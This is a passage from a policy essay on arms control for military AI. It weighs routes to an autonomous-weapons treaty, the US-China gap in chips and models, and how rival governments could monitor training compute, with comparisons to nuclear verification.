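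A treaty without the major powers might also influence them, as the landmine and cluster munitions bans did to some extent. Countries that joined would stop buying the banned weapons, and their banks might stop lending to the manufacturers. Members whose armies fight alongside the United States would need to know which American weapons they could lawfully work with. The cluster munitions treaty requires its members to discourage other countries from using the weapons, but lets them take part in joint operations with those countries.

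However, the treaty would not bind the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". They might all be safer with restrictions, but each fears that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit its restraint. The five countries that left the landmine treaty acted on a similar fear. Their withdrawals are good evidence that a ban is fragile when a dangerous neighbour hasn't joined. About 160 other states have stayed in the treaty, though most of them face no comparable threat.

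The landmine and cluster munitions bans also relied on public outrage, which may be weaker for military AI. Lost legs and fields of unexploded bombs are plain evidence of the weapons that caused them. A drone strike rarely leaves such evidence of whether a person approved it, so public pressure, like the threat of retaliation, would work better for rules about targets than for rules about human approval.

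The 98 states in the coalition's count may not all support a treaty outside the CCW. In September, South Africa asked for a clear mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW. India and South Korea also wanted to keep the work there.

Another option is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority of the 128 parties (65) agrees, the UN must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots reported in August that 66 parties were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. That would be just enough, but some of them may not be willing to override the objections of Russia and the United States. Article 8 also leaves room for dispute about voting, since it says only that the conference may agree on protocols "with the full participation of all States represented". Russia could attend and insist on consensus there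 as well.

The General Assembly could also start negotiations by a vote. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, points out that the Assembly is more flexible than the CCW. The Assembly voted to start negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

A separate treaty would probably set stricter rules, but the CCW is more likely to include the countries whose weapons matter most. Supporters of a treaty don't have to choose yet. They can spend 2027 trying to restore what the experts cut, especially the rules on modified weapons, and prepare a separate negotiation in case the major powers refuse to make the result binding. The risk of waiting is that more armies may depend on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028, whereas none depended on blinding lasers when governments agreed to ban them in 1995.

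## Could rivals limit the advanced AI behind military systems?

The rules that governments plan to draft in Geneva would cover autonomous weapons, but not the general-purpose models behind other military software. Maven, for example, has used Claude, which Anthropic also sells to businesses. Because an army and a law firm can use the same model, a limit would probably have to cover the most advanced models regardless of who used them. The limit would be easiest to apply during training, which takes thousands of specialised chips.

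### Progress has not levelled off

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. In later training, which is largely reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the company's software rewards good results.

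OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the model was in effect choosing between about 2% fewer likely options for each piece of text every year, and that number is now shrinking by about 14% a year.

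The jump may overstate how sudden the change was. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of delayed research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement error, which he doubts, but he notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. METR pointed out on 5 December that two broader measures of ability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

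These doubts are not evidence that progress has stopped. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all the progress in that period came from training done after pretraining.

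Waiting for AI to plateau would delay verification further, and may not be necessary. SALT I limited missile silos while warheads were still changing, because the silos stayed easy to recognise. The closest equivalent to a silo for AI is the large data centre.

### China is further behind in chips than in models

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% as much computing power as the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, because it will make a quarter as many chips and its newest one does about a seventh as much work. They think Huawei will probably stay about four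 years behind until 2030. Both gaps in computing power are larger than the nuclear gap in 1962, when the United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

Chinese companies also use computing power abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the amount available to them through foreign cloud services in 2026 at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. That is roughly the combined computing power of all the chips Huawei will make that year.

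Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. Mozilla estimates the gap at four months for Chinese models that anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI said its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). In September ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still described China as closing the gap.

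According to more recent assessments, the gap is likely to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months. Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter essay *AI* that Chinese companies had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented just outside China, and the outputs of American models, used to train their own. In November the American government and AI companies moved to block all three.

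Equality mattered less to the superpowers than each side's ability to destroy the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an equivalent that some researchers have proposed for AI. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", any country that tried to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. If sabotage worked reliably, no country could count on keeping a lead, so all would have more reason to accept limits. But this is still a theory, and attempted sabotage could start a war.

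### Why the leader might refuse

A country that expects a lasting lead has little reason to accept limits. Suppose the winner of the AI race gains 10 and the loser loses 14. An agreement that stopped either side from winning would leave each side 1 worse off, mainly because of monitoring. The table shows what each side would expect from racing instead.

| Chance that the United States wins | United States expects | China expects | Who prefers the agreement? |
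|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.0 | −2.0 | Both |
| 60% | 0.4 | −4.4 | Only China |
| 80% | 5.2 | −9.2 | Only China |

When neither side knows who will win, both can be better off with an agreement. A shared danger can have the same effect. If accidents in a rushed race also lowered each side's expected payoff by 3, the United States would prefer the agreement at a 60% chance of winning, though still not at 80%. But uncertainty helps only if both sides are realistic about the odds. Without the accident risk, both would refuse if each believed it had a 60% chance of winning.

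The evidence about who will win the AI race is mixed, so a government can find support for whichever view it already holds. The gap in chips suggests that the American lead will last, while the gap in models suggests that China could close it within a year.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should refuse limits on AI because it is ahead. In their view, China wants an agreement in order to slow its rivals, and would cheat while American companies obeyed the law. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips and chip-making tools. They also cite estimates that the advantage from controlling these supplies could halve in five to ten years. If that is right, the United States might get better terms by negotiating before the advantage fades, but this would not persuade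 a government that expects to win the race within five years.

The US government has so far preferred agreements with American companies to cooperation with China. In early October 2026, soon after his September summit with Xi, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He also announced a voluntary safety accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies.

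Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which rivals warn each other about large training runs but remain free to carry them out. This would reduce the risk of one side panicking when surprised. Both sides might accept it if they expected to keep developing AI and thought that a small lead would not last. A leading side that expected a permanent monopoly would refuse, because a warning would give its rival time to respond.

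### How compute monitoring would work

In Daley's example, the United States and China would each agree to declare any training run above a set amount of computing. Each government would require its companies to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint technical body would compare the records with other evidence and ask for access if something looked wrong. Other countries would have to cooperate too, since companies can rent chips abroad.

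**Chip inventories** would come first. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so they could report every sale, and buyers could report where each chip was. Outsiders can already check part of this. Cottier and Bye studied satellite images of a Huawei site where three zones contain almost identical buildings. One zone had few cooling towers, so they concluded it was unlikely to house powerful AI chips, which produce far more heat than ordinary servers. In the other two, they used the size and number of cooling units to estimate how much electricity the computers could draw, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

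One satellite-based estimate put the computing power of a single AI data centre at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Analysts can find a large AI data centre from space and judge its rough size, but the range for this site is wider than the estimate itself. National totals are even less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, which includes ordinary data centres, is over 24 gigawatts for China and 56 for the United States.

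**Declared training runs** would come next. An operator would report in advance how many chips it planned to use and for how long. Suppose this applied to runs above a threshold of one million chip-days, where one chip-day is one H100 running for a day. The Huawei site could reach the threshold in about 12 days and Colossus 2 in less than one, but a cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost three years. The European Union's AI Act already uses a similar threshold, and developers must notify the European Commission when they cross it. But the Act binds companies and was not designed to let rival governments check each other.

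Inspectors would then compare the chips in a data centre with the declared list, which is fairly easy. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. Secret data centres would be a harder problem, as undeclared sites were for nuclear inspectors in Iraq.

**Hardware-based reporting** would help show what the chips had been doing. In a 2023 design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could later take fingerprints from a sample of chips, repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints. In theory, cryptography could let a developer prove a run had stayed within the rules without revealing the model or its data.

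| Step | What people can already do | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Estimate sales and the size of large data centres | A complete register that rivals share and check |
| Declared training runs | Require companies to notify their own regulators | Advance declarations between rivals |
| Inspection | Check samples of missiles and nuclear material | Visits by one rival to another's AI data centres |
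| Hardware-based reporting | Measure and reduce leaks of information in six narrow verification tasks | A system that can withstand tampering by a government |

The six tasks come from recent research that Daley describes. He considers the research useful but says nobody knows whether the same protection would hold across a whole monitoring system that a government was trying to defeat.

Even a complete system would leave a lot of military AI alone, including small drones like Russia's V2U and any model that already existed.

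### Are chips like plutonium?

Supporters of compute monitoring often compare advanced chips with the material for nuclear bombs. For example, McNamara (2024) suggested in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments could track chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium or plutonium.

| | Uranium and plutonium for bombs | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
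| Scarcity | A state needs special plants to make it | Few companies make them, but in the millions |
| Traceability | It gives off radiation | Large groups need visible power and cooling, but a single chip is easy to hide |
| Civilian use | Mainly electricity and research, at isolated sites | Research, business and government work, often in the same building |
| Quantity and danger | About eight kilograms of plutonium is roughly enough for a bomb | The number needed for a given ability keeps falling |

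The comparison between advanced chips and nuclear material is strongest on scarcity. Baker explains that nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting the material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck, and a country can't easily build its own factory for them. Chips also go out of date within a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands, so a secret stock of chips would gradually become less useful.

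Chips are harder to trace than nuclear material. Inspectors could give every chip a serial number, but a missing chip doesn't give off radiation that would help them find it. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, alleging that they had misled the suppliers about where the servers would go.

Civilian use is a larger difference between nuclear technology and AI. An inspector in a nuclear reactor learns little about the rest of the economy, but one data centre may serve a bank, a university and an intelligence agency, so an inspector there could learn about all three. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, advanced computing is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, the combination with the worst prospects for arms control.

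The comparison is weakest in linking quantity to danger. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 model needed about 1/44 as much computing as a 2019 model to do equally well.

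| Size of cluster | Time for a run of one million chip-days | Time for the same result after a 44-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 1,000 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 chips | 100 days | 2.3 days |
| 81,000 chips | 12 days | 7 hours |

The largest models may not have improved at the same rate, since Patel and Han's experiments were small and used fairly easy tests. But even much slower gains would eventually let a training run below the threshold produce a model that the threshold was meant to cover. Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but it would then apply to more and more ordinary companies. Limits on plutonium are less vulnerable to this problem, because bomb designers can learn to use less of it but not 44 times less.

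Computing after pretraining weakens the link further. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of ability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which a threshold could also count. Letting a finished model work on a problem for longer can also improve its results, but that computing would be much harder to count, and it runs on the same chips that serve millions of civilian customers.

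A state could also steal a copy of a trained model, but nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium.

### Limiting what models can do

Another option is to measure the models instead of the chips. Pachocki proposes that companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety rules. As Kaplan (2026) describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would account for efficiency gains, because a better training method would lower the loss even without extra chips.

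Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures, but he sees loss as a flawed basis for limits. Loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit while making its models much more capable. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Mowshowitz points out that different companies' figures are hard to compare because loss depends on the data and on how the software divides text into pieces.

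Rival governments would mainly struggle to get access to the models. A satellite can find a data centre but can't measure a model's loss. An inspector would have to test the model or trust equipment that did so, and would also need to know that the company had not kept a better model elsewhere. Companies face the same trade-off between transparency and security as armies. Pachocki acknowledged that even voluntary publication had a drawback, since it gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of its position.

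A loss figure also wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to understand how models work internally, but their methods don't produce conclusions that all experts would accept.

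### Baker's case for starting early

In 2023, Baker gave one of the first detailed arguments that experience with nuclear arms control is encouraging for AI. Baker argued that if governments and companies prepared, the main foreseeable problems of checking large training runs could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already managed.

The first problem is that governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are. But almost all states have told inspectors where their nuclear plants are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. The second is cost, though Baker roughly estimated that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. The third is that there is no existing system to build on. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors,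 for example, began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear plants.

Baker therefore recommended that engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing what their owners do with them, and that governments set up a limited monitoring system they could quickly expand in a crisis.

The nuclear record supports the second recommendation well. The argument depends much more on the first, because Baker's comparison works only if engineers succeed. Three years later, they have still not shown that such a system could withstand a determined government. The comparison of locations may also be too optimistic. Missile silos could survive some attacks, and each superpower had many of them, but a country may have only a few data centres large enough to train the most advanced models. If its rivals were considering sabotage, they could use a list of those sites to choose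 targets.

### How fear of spying can feed on itself

Daley, who writes after three more years of progress, is more worried about secrecy. His main argument is that problems which earlier negotiators could treat separately make one another worse in AI:

1. A government fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts what they can see.
2. With less information, its rival is less sure that it is complying.
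3. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Inspectors in a data centre might learn how quickly a country could assemble computing power in an emergency, which sites work for the armed forces and how a company organises its training runs. Even if an operator declared only how many chips were busy each week, a rival could combine those figures with satellite images, job advertisements and published research to work out when the next model would be ready.

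AI makes this worse because it can also analyse the evidence. Better software may detect more violations, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data. A government must consider what its rival could learn from stored records using software developed five years later. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system could make an agreement harder to reach.

Earlier negotiators sometimes escaped this spiral. The United States asked for fewer test-ban inspections as seismometers improved, and it settled for limited access in the INF talks. But seismometers record little besides ground movement, and better software would not reveal much more in an X-ray of a missile stage. It might reveal much more in records of how a data centre works, so Daley's concern is reasonable, although no AI agreement has tested it.

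He suggests three ways to slow the cycle:

- **Filter the information.** Designers should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, test how much their system leaks when someone combines many reports, and let the inspected country check what inspectors collected and kept.
- **Test the doubts.** Experts should agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to study, disclose who pays them and publish how uncertain their results are. A trusted panel could examine sensitive methods in private.
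- **Start joint testing now.** Scientists from rival countries should try out monitoring methods before their governments take fixed positions, as seismologists did for the test ban, but in months instead of decades.

The parties would also have to agree on what happens after a violation. If monitors discovered a banned training run only after someone had copied the finished model, they would be too late to prevent breakout. Daley wants chips to report during training, with a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Penalties could start with extra inspections and escalate to losing access to the other side's market.

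Daley says these measures would slow the cycle but not end it. Filtering can't stop a country from spying by other means, and technical tests can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. The tests would be most useful for exposing weak objections. If a critic said a country could secretly train an advanced model on scattered chips, both sides could look at test results instead of arguing about what might be possible.

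### Can anyone count and cap an industry?

Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. They argue that it is a mistake to treat AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors can count and negotiators can cap. AI is a general industrial capability that depends on chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. The same model can draft a legal document in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (By the pair's own account, Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument.)

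This is a strong objection to any agreement about how people use models, because no inspector could watch every request a model receives. It also raises a fair concern about computing thresholds, which limit only one ingredient of AI while the others keep improving.

Outsiders can still estimate some AI hardware. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips in a Chinese data centre from cooling towers and sales figures, without help from Huawei. States have also put limits on industries before. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires thousands of ordinary factories to report on certain chemicals, although inspectors can't follow every use of them.

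Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips. The United States can't deny advanced chips to China unless it knows who buys them, where they go and who rents them. Dodge and Hochberg admit that enforcement is poor, and cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Such gaps would also weaken a shared inventory, and governments could start closing them under existing export rules without waiting for a treaty.
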